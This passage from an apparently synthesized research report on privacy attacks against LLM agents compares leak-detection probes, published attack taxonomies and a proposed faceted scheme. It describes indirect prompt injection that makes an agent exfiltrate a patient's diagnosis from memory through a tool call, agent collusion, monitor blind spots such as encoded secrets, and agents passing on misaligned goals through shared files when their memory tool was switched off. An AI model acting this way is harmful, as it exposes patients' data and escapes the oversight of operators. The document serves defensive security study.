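and raises an alarm if s exceeds a threshold. Raghav trained the weights w and b on earlier episodes in which he knew which responses had leaked. He set the threshold so that 5% of the calls in harmless development episodes would trigger an alarm. A call here is one request to the model.

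On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 82% of the leaking calls. A commercial model that read the transcript without training on the task caught 26% at a similar rate of alarms. A simple classifier based on the words in the transcript did nearly as well as the probe when Raghav trained it on the same calls, so the probe's advantage came mostly from training. When comparing a leaking call with a non-leaking one from the same scenario and round, the probe gave the leaking call a higher score 98% of the time, the word-based classifier 96% and the commercial model 75%.

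The word-based classifier may be more practical because a probe needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally lacks.

False alarms are a serious problem for both. The test episodes in which a peer asked for the secret averaged about 20 scored calls. At an alarm rate of 5% per call, a harmless episode of that length would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of at least one alarm if alarms were independent. Raghav reports that stopping an agent at any alarm would halt most harmless episodes, and that a second check of the text doesn't solve this. The probe also responds to disclosures that the operator permits, so it seems to detect upcoming disclosures more than rule violations.

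The warning also comes late. The probe was only moderately good at predicting a leak in the current or next round, and poor at predicting whether an episode would ever end in one. It could still let an overseer hold back a single message for review, which would disrupt the task much less than ending it.

Because the secrets were random strings, an ordinary filter could have found them by exact match if it had checked every output. A filter that checked only tool calls would have missed the 44% of Qwen3-32B leaks in the development episodes that were plain replies posted to the team's channel. Raghav didn't test paraphrased or encoded secrets, for which a warning before the agent writes the text would be most valuable.

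The probe also examines one agent at a time, and it was trained on agents that resisted and then gave in. Two agents that had agreed from the start to exchange patient records might show no such change. Sentinel monitors a conversation shared by several agents and quarantines violations, but Ogundoyin and Ikram describe it as only a proof of concept.

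## Which taxonomies exist, and how do they classify the same attack?

A clinic choosing among these defences has to decide which kinds of attack it is most worried about. Researchers and security organisations have published several taxonomies that could help. Some sort attacks by method, others by the part of the agent that leaks or by who ends up seeing the data.

Suppose the clinic's scheduling agent calls an outside booking service, and the service's reply contains a hidden instruction. The agent follows the instruction by retrieving the patient's diagnosis from long-term memory and sending it to the service in the next call. This attack is much simpler than SPORE, but in both, the instruction enters through a tool's reply, the data comes from memory, and the data leaves through a tool call. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) reports a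 version in which the instruction is in a web page.

### Attack families in AgentLeak

El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that earlier taxonomies, designed for standalone models, leave out attacks on tools, memory and coordination between agents. They created AgentLeak's taxonomy as a standard vocabulary for comparing benchmarks and finding gaps in defences. It has 32 classes in six families, based on where the attacker gets in and what the attack works on.

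| Family | Classes | Examples named in the paper | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and instruction | 6 | Direct injection, role confusion, format coercion | 79.8% (77.2–82.2) |
| Indirect and tool-surface | 6 | Indirect injection, tool poisoning, retrieval traps | 78.9% (75.1–82.3) |
| Memory and persistence | 5 | Memory exfiltration, vector store manipulation, log exploitation | 79.6% (74.2–84.1) |
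| Multi-agent coordination | 8 | Cross-agent collusion, delegation exploits, shared memory poisoning | 82.9% (77.8–87.1) |
| Reasoning and chain-of-thought | 5 | Logic-puzzle jailbreaks, forged reasoning, reasoning hijacks | Not reported |
| Evasion and obfuscation | 2 | Encoding tricks, detection evasion | Not reported |

The paper names only these 17 classes, and El Yagoubi and colleagues' project page doesn't list the other 15. Anyone who wants to use the full taxonomy would have to look for the rest in the public code and scenarios.

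The named classes also lack definitions. "Cross-agent collusion" could mean two agents working together against a third, or a single compromised agent deceiving another. The paper describes the coordination family as attacks that exploit trust between agents, which fits the second meaning at least as well as the first.

The example attack could belong to both the tool-surface family, because it is an indirect injection through a tool, and the memory family, because it exfiltrates memory.

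The choice of family affects how strong an attacker the taxonomy assumes. El Yagoubi and colleagues assign the prompt, tool-surface and evasion families to weak attackers, and the memory, coordination and reasoning families to strong attackers, who control a tool or an agent. The booking-service attacker therefore counts as weak if the attack is classified under tools, but strong if it is classified under memory. MEXTRA also extracts memory, but its attacker can be an ordinary user who can only send queries.

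The experiments don't seem to have followed this assignment either. The prompt and tool-surface families account for 1,476 tests, but the benchmark has only 250 weak-attack scenarios, or 1,250 runs across five models, so at least 226 of the 1,476 tests must have run at the strong level.

### What the success rates measure

The four measured attack families have almost the same success rate. Coordination attacks have the highest, but the intervals overlap, and the four-point difference from tool-surface attacks could easily be chance. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the similarity. Current defences may be so weak that every kind of attack succeeds about equally often, or most leaks may be paraphrases, which are hard to stop whatever the attack method.

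A simpler explanation is that the success rate also counts leaks that would have happened without an attack. All four families could then have similar rates even if some of the attacks caused no leaks, so the figures can't show which family is most dangerous.

The paper says its aggregate results include the two unmeasured families, but the overall success rate of 79.9% doesn't seem to include them. That rate is based on 1,983 tests, which is exactly the total for the other four families. The results by attack level cover 2,464 attacked runs, about 480 more than the results by family. The additional runs probably belong to the reasoning and evasion families.

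### Separate lists for data, outcomes and vectors

Lahjouji and Colaco use three lists to describe a disclosure instead of assigning it to one family.

| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| Data surface: where the information is | Databases and warehouses; tables and files; RAG collections; tools and external services; agent memory; communication between agents |
| Disclosure outcome: what kind of disclosure occurs | Direct output; intermediate step; schema and metadata; inference and aggregation; compositional leakage; policy and consent violation |
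| Attack vector: how it is triggered | Prompt injection; memory poisoning; over-permissioned access; compromised peer |

They separate the surfaces by access rules and typical leaks rather than storage format. A spreadsheet and a database table can hold the same rows, but normally only the database controls who may read them. Memory and inter-agent communication are unusual because each holds data and also carries it elsewhere.

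An intermediate-step leak happens before the final answer, for example in a database query or a tool argument. A schema leak reveals how the data is organised. For example, a column called "HIV status" shows that a clinic records this information, even if no patient's entry leaks. In a policy or consent violation, accurate data goes to the wrong recipient or is used for the wrong purpose. With inference, unlike compositional leakage, a single reply is enough to work out the hidden fact.

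The survey is meant as a reference for people who build or review agents. Its tables link surfaces to outcomes, outcomes to vectors, and outcomes to defences. A designer adding long-term memory to an agent can look up which disclosures arise there, what triggers them and what prevents them. The tables also help designers identify unlikely disclosures. For example, Lahjouji and Colaco consider schema leaks rare in memory, tools and communication between agents.

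In the booking-service attack, the data surface is memory, the vector is prompt injection, and the outcome is an intermediate-step leak, because the agent sends the diagnosis in a tool argument. It is also a consent violation if the patient didn't agree to share her diagnosis. Tools are a second data surface, since the survey lists call arguments among the sensitive data that tools handle.

### Doubtful entries in the linking tables

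Some entries don't fit the survey's own definitions. Lahjouji and Colaco put attacks that extract stored memories under inference and aggregation, which they define as disclosing information that the agent never returns word for word. But the agents in the MEXTRA experiments returned the actual queries of other users, which is direct output.

They also rate prompt injection as an unlikely trigger for inference and aggregation, yet their description of that outcome includes using prompt injection to extract large parts of a private document collection.

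The survey's rating of memory poisoning is also doubtful. It lists memory poisoning as an unlikely cause of policy and consent violations, but in the *ZoneClaw* example, a false rule in OpenClaw's memory caused the user's emails to go to the wrong recipient. These ratings could be corrected without changing the three lists.

The list of vectors includes over-permissioned access, which means that the agent can reach more data than its task requires. This makes many attacks worse, but it isn't an attack method itself. If the scheduling agent didn't need the diagnosis to book an appointment, the example attack involves both prompt injection and over-permissioned access.

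### Sorting leaks by component

*The dark side of autonomous intelligence* (2026), a survey in *Frontiers in Computer Science*, sorts leaks by the part of the agent in which they occur. Its purpose is to help designers find where private data can escape. It has five classes:

- Memory-induced leakage, such as one user's data appearing in another user's session
- Tool-mediated leakage, through outside services and their logs
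- Planning and reasoning-based leakage, in which the agent's plans or intermediate reasoning reveal private information
- Inter-agent communication leakage
- Feedback loop leakage, in which the agent reuses leaked information and exposes it again

The booking-service attack fits best under tool-mediated leakage, where the survey lists injected instructions in tool outputs. But the diagnosis came from long-term memory, so the attack also fits memory-induced leakage, which the survey describes as including attacks on stored data. If the attack repeats and each round exposes more records, feedback loop leakage fits too.

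The survey reports two tests of its taxonomy. Every known attack had to fit at least one class, and each class had to correspond to a different part of the architecture. The researchers also mapped 27 documented cases to the taxonomy, and all of them fit, but a case could belong to more than one class. The tests therefore show that the components are distinct, but not that two people would classify the same attack the same way.

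The survey defines five classes but maps the cases to six "leakage pathways", of which two concern memory, two concern tools, and none concerns planning. An analyst who follows the pathways would label the booking-service attack as indirect prompt injection, which is a method rather than a component.

The same survey links agent risks to STRIDE, an older classification of threats to software. In that scheme, prompt injection is tampering and data leakage is information disclosure, so the example attack again has two labels.

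### Sorting incidents by victim and viewer

*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) covers language models in general and includes incidents that involve no attack on a model. It describes each incident by the data exposed, the victim, the person who sees the data, and the model's role.

| Incident | Role of the model |
|---|---|
| The model repeats its training data | Data store |
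| Chats leak through the provider or without informed consent | Not directly involved |
| Chats or other context leak through the model's inputs and outputs | Autonomous agent |
| The model infers personal attributes from seemingly harmless data | Inference engine |
| The model gathers scattered public information about someone | Search engine |

All the attacks on agents' memories and tools, including the booking-service attack, belong in the middle row. In that attack, the victim is the patient, the viewer is a malicious third party, and the model acts as an autonomous agent. The row also covers accidents, such as Mireshghallah and Li's example of an assistant in voice mode that speaks a remembered private detail aloud in public.

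This grouping is too broad for choosing a defence, but it suits the paper's purpose of showing that privacy research neglects many real risks. The researchers classified 1,322 papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 48.4% dealt with training data, 43.6% with leaks of chats through providers, and only 2.0% with the risks of agents.

The column for victims and viewers gives information that the component-based scheme lacks. For instance, it would distinguish between a booking service that steals a diagnosis and a family member who overhears it. But it doesn't cover every agent attack well. For leaks through inputs and outputs, the table lists only a malicious third party as the viewer, whereas MEXTRA's attacker is another user of the same agent.

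### Sorting threats by origin

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a broader security survey, groups threats by origin. Endogenous threats come from flaws in the agent, exogenous threats from an outside attacker, and interaction threats from exchanges between the agent and its surroundings. These three groups contain 17 families.

To explain why the same problems recur in different agents, the researchers also define six underlying failures. They assign each family one main failure and up to two others that make it worse. The main failure behind indirect prompt injection is "instruction boundary collapse", where the agent doesn't separate commands from content. This applies to the booking-service attack, because the agent treats part of the service's reply as a command.

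Xu and colleagues class indirect prompt injection as exogenous and describe exogenous threats as running in one direction. That description fits a single hidden instruction better than it fits SPORE, where the attacker reads the stolen records and uses them to choose the next cue. A long version of the example attack could therefore count as an interaction threat.

None of the 17 families is specifically about privacy. An injected instruction gets the same label whether it makes the agent send out a diagnosis or cancel appointments. This makes sense for studying how attackers gain control, but a count of attacks by family wouldn't show how many exposed private data.

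### The practitioners' schemes

Security teams often use taxonomies from industry groups and standards bodies, which cover privacy attacks along with many other kinds.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. It is a list of priorities, and one attack can involve several entries. "Memory and Context Poisoning" and "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" are two of the ten risks. Collusion would probably fit best under a third, "Rogue Agents". The memory entry concerns content that an attacker plants. No entry is specifically about memory exfiltration, but OWASP's separate 2025 list for LLM applications includes "Sensitive Information Disclosure".

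The booking-service attack fits "Agent Goal Hijack" because the hidden instruction redirects the agent. It also fits "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" because the agent then uses a legitimate tool to send out the diagnosis.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS separates tactics (an attacker's aims at different stages) from techniques (the methods), so analysts can describe an attack as a sequence. In autumn 2025 MITRE added several techniques for agents, including "AI Agent Context Poisoning", which has a variant for memory, and "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". None of them was specific to messages between agents.

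In ATLAS, the booking-service attack begins with indirect prompt injection and ends with exfiltration through a tool call. It also counts as memory poisoning only if the attacker changes what the agent remembers.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning sorts attacks on generative models mainly by the attacker's objective, which may be to disrupt the system, corrupt its output, obtain private information or misuse the model. It also distinguishes attacks through the supply chain, direct prompts and indirect prompt injection. Under this taxonomy, the example attack is an indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy. The taxonomy has no main category for agent memory or for communication between agents.

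### Where memory and communication belong

The schemes differ most in how they treat the two subjects that matter most for memory exfiltration and collusion.

| Scheme | Agent memory | Communication between agents |
|---|---|---|
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | A family of attacks, but shared memory poisoning is under coordination | A family of attacks that includes collusion |
| Lahjouji and Colaco | A data surface; memory poisoning is also a vector | A data surface; a compromised peer is also a vector |
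| *The dark side of autonomous intelligence* | A class of leakage | A class of leakage |
| Mireshghallah and Li | Part of leakage through inputs and outputs | No separate class |
| Xu and colleagues | Flaws in maintaining context, or poisoning by an attacker | Four families of interaction threats |
| OWASP (2025) | A risk that concerns planted content | A separate risk |
| MITRE ATLAS (2025 additions) | A variant of context poisoning | No specific technique |
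| NIST (2025) | No main category | No main category |

Only AgentLeak has a named class for collusion. An analyst using Lahjouji and Colaco's scheme would have to label two colluding agents as compromised peers, a label that also covers one peer acting alone, so the record would not show whether the agents had coordinated.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are even harder to classify. The label "compromised peer" is wrong because no attacker had compromised them, and AgentLeak's coordination family fits only partly because the agents weren't mainly exploiting each other's trust.

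### The example attack under each scheme

| Scheme | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Tool-surface attack or memory attack | The instruction enters through a tool, and the data comes from memory |
| Lahjouji and Colaco | Memory and tools; prompt injection; intermediate-step leak and possibly a consent violation | Separate lists record the data, method and outcome |
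| *The dark side of autonomous intelligence* | Tool-mediated leakage, possibly also memory-induced | The attack passes through two components |
| Mireshghallah and Li | Leakage through inputs and outputs | The model acts as an agent and a third party receives the data |
| Xu and colleagues | Exogenous threat: indirect prompt injection | An outsider starts the attack |
| OWASP (2025) | Goal hijack and tool misuse | The instruction redirects the agent, which then misuses a tool |
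| MITRE ATLAS (2025) | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration through a tool call | Each step has its own technique |
| NIST (2025) | Indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy | The taxonomy combines the attacker's objective and method |

Many of these labels are compatible. An analyst could record both "indirect prompt injection" and "intermediate-step leak" for the same attack, because the first describes how the attack began and the second describes how the diagnosis got out. The labels conflict only when a scheme requires a single choice, as AgentLeak does when it reports a success rate for each family.

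### Why the labels differ

Most of the differences between taxonomies arise because the attack has an entry point, a source of data and an exit. If a taxonomy allows only one label per attack, the label has to be based on one of these parts, and which part is used determines whether the attack looks like a tool problem or a memory problem. Mireshghallah and Li cite a similar analysis, in which agents become risky when they have access to private data, read untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. The booking-service attack requires all three conditions.

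How a clinic classifies the attack affects which defence it chooses. If it files the attack under tools, it might check the replies of outside services for hidden instructions. If it files the attack under memory, it might limit which records the agent can retrieve for a booking. Both defences would help, but a clinic using only one label could miss the other defence. Lahjouji and Colaco's tables are more useful here because they match an intermediate-step leak with information-flow control, which tracks the diagnosis from memory to the tool call.

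The taxonomies also differ in how they treat reading memory and writing to it. OWASP's and MITRE's memory entries are about poisoning, while AgentLeak's memory family includes exfiltration. In the example, the agent only reads its memory. If the booking service also made the agent store an instruction to repeat the attack next week, OWASP's memory entry would apply as well, even though the first call would leak the same diagnosis.

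The schemes also treat accidents differently. Suppose the booking service sends an ordinary reply, and the agent includes the diagnosis in its next call by mistake. Mireshghallah and Li would still classify this as leakage through inputs and outputs. Lahjouji and Colaco could record the same surface and outcome, but not prompt injection as the vector. In AgentLeak, the leak would count in the results even though there was no attack, but it wouldn't belong to any of the six attack families.

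Totals from different schemes are therefore hard to compare. If one hospital files the example under tools and another files it under memory, their reports will suggest different threats even though the attack was the same. A third hospital that uses ATLAS might record two techniques for one incident, so its technique total would be higher than its incident total.

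## Can a sound taxonomy of agent privacy attacks be built?

Hospitals could combine their reports only if they all classified the same attack in the same way. Computer security had this problem in the 1990s. Howard and Longstaff (1998) observed in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* that organisations were collecting plenty of information about attacks but couldn't combine or compare much of it because each used its own terms. The criteria that security researchers developed at the time also apply to attacks on agents.

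### What a taxonomy has to achieve

Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) collected 50 security flaws, most of them in operating systems, in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*. They classified every flaw by how it entered the system, when it entered, and where in the system it appeared. For example, a programmer might accidentally leave out an input check (how) while writing the source code (when) for the operating system's file management (where).

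Landwehr and colleagues argue that a taxonomy is never neutral, because it contains a theory of its subject. It determines what people record about each case and which cases they treat as alike, so a designer should begin with the decisions the taxonomy has to support. For example, if most software flaws are accidental, an organisation might spend more on code reviews, but if most are malicious, hiring more trustworthy programmers might be better.

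Of the flaws they collected, 22 arose during requirements and design, and 15 arose while source code was being written. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from these counts because they selected the cases rather than sampling them at random. The same caution applies to counts of attacks on agents, since researchers choose which attacks to build and publish.

Howard and Longstaff list six criteria for a satisfactory taxonomy, which they credit to a 1994 book by Edward Amoroso:

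- **Mutually exclusive:** a case that belongs to one class belongs to no other.
- **Exhaustive:** the classes together cover every possible case.
- **Unambiguous:** the definitions are precise enough to leave no doubt about where a case belongs.
- **Repeatable:** different people who classify the same case reach the same result.
- **Accepted:** the classes are logical and intuitive enough for others to adopt.
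- **Useful:** the classification gives insight into the field.

They expect even a satisfactory taxonomy to fall short on some of these, because it only approximates reality. They still criticized Landwehr and colleagues' scheme because it includes terms such as "Trojan horse" and "virus" that had no agreed definition, it needs several classes called "other", and many real attacks fit more than one of its classes.

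*A Software Flaw Taxonomy* repeats another of Howard's objections, that a virus isn't a flaw. The flaw is the defect that allows the infection. Lists of attacks on agents similarly mix different kinds of thing. AgentLeak's classes include both "direct injection", which is a method, and "memory exfiltration", which is a result that an attacker could achieve by direct injection.

### Classifying by harm

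In his 2006 article *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove sorted privacy problems by the activities that harm people and largely left aside the techniques behind them. His taxonomy has 16 kinds of problem in four groups.

| Group | Kinds of problem |
|---|---|
| Information collection | Surveillance; interrogation |
| Information processing | Aggregation; identification; insecurity; secondary use; exclusion |
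| Information dissemination | Breach of confidentiality; disclosure; exposure; increased accessibility; blackmail; appropriation; distortion |
| Invasion | Intrusion; decisional interference |

Several of these fit the attacks on agents. Aggregation means combining pieces of data about a person, as the questioner did to infer John's possible heart problem. Identification means linking data to a particular individual, which a malicious tool could do by requiring users to log in. A booking service that sells its customers' diagnoses to advertisers is an example of secondary use.

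Howard and Longstaff also considered sorting attacks into three classes by result: corrupted information, leaked information and denial of service. They found that so few classes give little insight. Every attack that leaks private data would fall into the same class. Solove's taxonomy avoids this problem because it separates the different ways a leak can hurt someone.

Classifying attacks by harm is more useful to regulators and victims than to engineers. MEXTRA and SPORE can expose the same diagnosis and cause the same harm, but memory isolation stops only MEXTRA. The harm also depends on what the recipient does later, since a thief might use a diagnosis for blackmail or never read it. An experiment with invented patients can't show which would happen. It therefore seems best to record harm separately, once it is known.

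### Why a single list of attacks fails

Howard and Longstaff examined lists of attack types, including one with 24 terms, and found that such lists generally fail all six criteria. The terms overlap, since a virus can contain a logic bomb, and attackers usually combine several methods. The booking-service attack is hard to classify for the same reason, because it combines an injection, memory and a tool call. A new class could cover that combination, but the list would then need a class for every other combination.

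A tie-breaking rule would be simpler. If analysts agreed to classify every attack by its entry point, for instance, the booking-service attack would always count as a tool attack. This could make the categories mutually exclusive and the classifications repeatable. However, the record would no longer show that the diagnosis came from memory, so a clinic couldn't use its own reports to find out how often memory leaked.

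Sorting by stage has a similar drawback. Lin and colleagues organise their survey by the stages of a memory's life cycle, and the sharing and propagation stage covers the spread of planted content, the extraction of records, membership inference and accidental disclosure. This is convenient for a survey, but a defence against one of these four may do nothing against the others, so the clinic couldn't choose a defence from the stage alone.

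A list can also link properties that vary independently, such as the type of attack and the strength of the attacker. El Yagoubi and colleagues assign memory attacks only to strong adversaries, but an ordinary user can carry out MEXTRA, which is a memory attack. A clinic that expected only weak attackers might wrongly conclude from the list that its agent's memory was safe.

### What similar success rates can show

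AgentLeak's success rates also count leaks that would have happened without an attack, so their similarity is poor evidence about whether the families really differ. A formula shows how large a difference it could hide. Let b be the share of runs that would leak without an attack, and a the share of the other runs in which the attack causes a leak. The measured success rate is then

s = b + (1 − b)a

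If b is about 0.69, the leak rate for messages without an attack, then a family of attacks that never worked would still have a 69% success rate, and one that always worked would have a 100% rate. The four-point gap between the highest and lowest families would correspond to a gap of about 13 points in a. The samples are small, so the true gap could be zero or more than twice as large.

*b* is only a guess. To measure *a* directly, researchers would have to run each scenario with and without the attack and report the results by family.

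Whether two classes of attack need different defences is a better reason to separate or merge them than how often the attacks succeed. Two classes could have equal success rates and still be distinct.

### Independent facets

The alternative is to describe each attack by several facets, which are independent dimensions on which every case receives a value. Landwehr and colleagues' three questions work like this. So does Howard and Longstaff's scheme, which describes an attack in five parts: the attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, which allows an action on a target and leads to an unauthorised result. The five parts have 34 possible values in total, and an analyst chooses one for each part.

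The following seven facets of privacy attacks on agents cover the differences that matter most for defence. They draw on the existing schemes, but the selection and the rules are an original proposal.

| Facet | Values | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Another user; author of content; tool provider; peer agent; no attacker | Record the access that the attack needs, even if a real attacker might have more |
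| Location of the data | Short-term memory; long-term memory; file or database; messages between agents | Record where the data is when the attack begins |
| Path out | Agent's output; tool call; message to another agent; file or log | Record the first channel that takes the data to someone not entitled to it |
| Persistence | None; current session; later sessions | Record how long the attacker's content has to stay with the agent |
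| Number of agents | One; two; more than two | Count the attacking agents and the agents that supply data |
| Coordination | Absent; present | Record it as present if two or more agents coordinate to obtain or pass on the data |
| Form of disclosure | Stated; inferred | Count a paraphrase as stated; count a disclosure as inferred if the recipient has to work it out |

The rule for location is necessary because stolen data nearly always passes through the model's context. Without the rule, one analyst might record the location for SPORE as long-term memory and another as short-term memory, and both could justify their choice.

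### Five attacks in the faceted scheme

The next table applies the facets to five attacks from earlier sections. The values are also this report's own synthesis of the published descriptions, not the original researchers' classifications, and no second person has checked them.

| Facet | MEXTRA | SPORE (malicious tool) | SwarmLeak (four attackers) | Compositional leakage | Memory-hopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
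| Attacker's position | Another user | Tool provider | Peer agent | Another user or peer agent | Author of content and tool provider |
| Location of the data | Long-term memory | Long-term memory | File or database | File or database | Not established |
| Path out | Agent's output | Tool call | Message to another agent | Agent's output or message | Tool call |
| Persistence | None | Current or later sessions | None or current session | None | Later sessions |
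| Number of agents | One | One | More than two | More than two | One for a theft, more to spread |
| Coordination | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Form of disclosure | Stated | Stated | Stated | Inferred | Stated |

A single list of attacks would probably put MEXTRA and SPORE in the same class, because both take records from long-term memory. Classifying them by facets separates them by the attacker's position, the path the data takes out, and persistence. Each difference points to a defence. How well memory isolation works depends on the attacker's position, limiting what a tool may receive restricts the path out, and provenance labels might reduce persistence.

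Compositional leakage is the only one of the five with an inferred disclosure, which is why filters that look for protected values miss it.

Facets can also help in designing experiments. In SwarmLeak, Farajidizaji and colleagues compared a single attacker with a swarm, which differed on two facets, the number of agents and coordination. A third condition, with four attackers who can't coordinate, would separate the effects of the two.

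### Cases with more than one value

Some cells in the table contain two values, so the facets are not fully exclusive in practice. The reasons differ from attack to attack.

In the compositional experiment, a language model asked the questions, but a human user with the same access could ask them too. A stricter rule could settle the classification, for example by treating any questioner outside the team of agents as a user. SPORE has two values for persistence because it comes in several versions, so analysts could code each version separately.

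Memory-hopping is harder to classify because it has several steps. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the attacker is first the author of a file and then the provider of the service that receives the infected assistants' files. Howard and Longstaff dealt with such cases by distinguishing an attack from an incident, which can consist of many attacks. An analyst could classify planting the instructions and each upload as separate steps of one incident.

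Classifying each step separately also shows where a defence could act. OpenClaw's tool for fetching web pages is on by default and blocks only private and internal addresses. Limiting the tool to a list of permitted public addresses could stop the upload, though the instructions might remain in the assistant's memory.

The location of the data in memory-hopping is "not established" because the study didn't measure how often the uploaded files contained private details, or where those details came from. An analyst should record such gaps rather than guess. The entry for MEXTRA lists one agent, but *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* tested only single-agent systems and leaves agents that share memory to future research, so the entry doesn't mean that the attack would fail against a team of agents.

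### The number of combinations

Facets multiply quickly. Lahjouji and Colaco have six data surfaces, six outcomes and four vectors, which already make 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 combinations. The seven facets above make

5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 2,880

combinations. No clinic could plan for each of them, and a table with 2,880 cells would be useless.

However, an analyst only has to learn the individual values, not their combinations. Lahjouji and Colaco's scheme has 16 values, and the seven facets have 23 in total. Reports can also count one or two facets at a time. For example, a clinic might count how many disclosures went out through tool calls, and then how many of those involved long-term memory.

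Making seven decisions about each case takes longer than making one, and a busy incident team may leave some facets blank. A team that only needs to send each case to the right engineer could record the path out and the location of the data, then add the other facets for serious incidents.

### Empty combinations

Many of the 2,880 combinations will have no cases, and 480 are impossible because a single agent can't coordinate with itself. Howard and Longstaff accept such gaps in their scheme, where it makes sense to authenticate to an account but not to a piece of data.

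Other combinations are empty because nobody has tried or reported them. For example, none of the five attacks in the table combines a tool provider with an inferred disclosure, but a booking service might infer a patient's illness from a series of harmless appointment requests. Such an attack is worth testing for, since its absence from the table doesn't show that agents are safe from it.

Landwehr and colleagues plotted their 50 flaws on charts to show which combinations occurred and which didn't. They suggested that an organisation with better data could direct its efforts at the largest clusters. The same charts would work for attacks on agents if readers remember how the cases were chosen, because a large cluster might only mean that many researchers find one kind of attack easy to test.

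### New kinds of agent

Agents change quickly, and new designs will not always fit a taxonomy's existing values. OpenClaw loads a file of accumulated knowledge into its context at startup, which makes that memory hard to classify as long-term or short-term. At OpenAI, agents communicated through folder names in a software store, a channel that no designer had planned.

A faceted scheme can accommodate some of these changes. If shared caches become an important source of leaks, someone can add "cache" to the location facet without changing the other six. Adding a new facet takes more work, because someone has to code all the old cases on it.

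Lin and colleagues describe a case that would need a sixth position in the scheme. They cite experiments in which researchers used system prompts to give agents misaligned goals. The agents could store those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. The developer normally writes the system prompt, and the scheme's five positions do not include the developer.

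An "other" value on each facet would give such cases a place, so they aren't forced into classes where they don't belong. An "other" class does suggest that a scheme may not be exhaustive, which is why Howard and Longstaff criticised such classes. If the share of cases under "other" grows, the scheme needs revising.

The seven facets also leave out how the attacker persuades the agent, so most of SwarmLeak's strategies, such as time pressure and a routine handoff, receive identical values. This is acceptable as long as the same defence works against all of them. If later research finds that some defences stop one kind of persuasion and not another, a facet for persuasion would be worth adding.

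### What counts as unauthorised

Analysts have to agree that an attack took place before they can classify it. Howard and Longstaff define "authorised" as approved by the system's owner or administrator, so the same action can be an attack on one system and normal on another. Landwehr and colleagues had the same difficulty deciding what counts as a flaw. Letting users install their own programs seems unsafe on an air traffic control system, but forbidding it on a personal computer seems absurd.

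For privacy, the owner's approval isn't enough. If the clinic's management decides to sell diagnoses to advertisers, the owner has authorised the disclosure, but the patients have not. Howard and Longstaff's definition therefore covers attacks against the clinic but not privacy violations by it.

Authorisation can also depend on the channel. El Yagoubi and colleagues' policy may allow a field in a message between agents but forbid it in a saved file. An analyst therefore has to consider both the data and where it went.

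No taxonomy can remove this dependence on context, but analysts could make it visible by recording which rule each disclosure broke, such as the operator's instructions, the patient's consent or the law. This is easy in SwarmLeak, because the victim had explicit instructions not to post the protected fields. Two analysts might reasonably disagree about a nurse who learns of an allergy she didn't strictly need to know about, but they could still agree on the location of the data and its path out.

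### Testing whether coders agree

The facets were designed to meet the first two criteria, but only a test can show whether they are unambiguous and repeatable. Two or more people would independently classify the same cases, using only the written rules. None of them should have helped design the scheme, because its designers may share assumptions that are missing from the rules.

Raw agreement can be misleading, since two people who often choose the same value will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

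κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders decide for 100 cases whether the data was in long-term memory. They agree on 80 cases, and each answers "yes" 70 times. They would agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 80% suggests.

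The researchers should report kappa for each facet, because a single overall figure would hide the facets with low agreement. If coders agreed on each facet 90% of the time and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all seven in only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of cases. Partial agreement is still useful, since two coders who disagree about persistence may agree about everything that matters for stopping the leak.

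For a fair comparison, the same coders should also classify the cases with a single list, such as AgentLeak's six families. The two schemes' kappas would not be directly comparable because the schemes have different numbers of classes. The researchers could instead ask the coders which defence each classification implies and measure how often their answers match.

### Which cases to include

The sample should include cases that coders are likely to disagree about, such as Tenable's attack on ChatGPT, in which a browsing model deceived the main model. A user would see one assistant, but an engineer might count two agents. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers on agents that do security work, found that researchers use "agent" inconsistently, some for a single model with tools and others for whole teams of planners and critics.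 The coders would need a rule, such as counting a model as a separate agent if it has its own context and exchanges messages with other models.

Another difficult case is the attack by Cui and colleagues, in which the attacker works out an account number from an altered version of it. Coders might disagree about whether the assistant stated the number or the attacker inferred it. The Hugging Face incident would test whether coders can classify coordination without an outside attacker.

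The sample also has to be large enough to measure agreement precisely. *The dark side of autonomous intelligence* mapped 27 cases to its classes. At that sample size, an observed agreement of 80% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 8 points for 100 cases.

### Existing evidence on agreement

El Yagoubi and colleagues had pairs of experts judge which private fields a task required. Agreement between the experts ranged from a kappa of 0.75 in the corporate scenarios to 0.82 in healthcare. Language models that judged whether a passage leaked information agreed with each other at 0.82 to 0.87. These results are encouraging, because deciding what a task requires is probably harder than identifying the channel through which data left. But they don't show whether people would assign the same attack to the same class.

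Real incidents have also been classified on a large scale. In *Security Incidents on the Internet*, Howard (1998) developed a taxonomy and used it to analyse 4,299 incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center, a US response team, between 1989 and 1995. He notes that knowledge of actual incidents was limited and mostly anecdotal before then. Knowledge of attacks on agents is similarly limited and anecdotal today.

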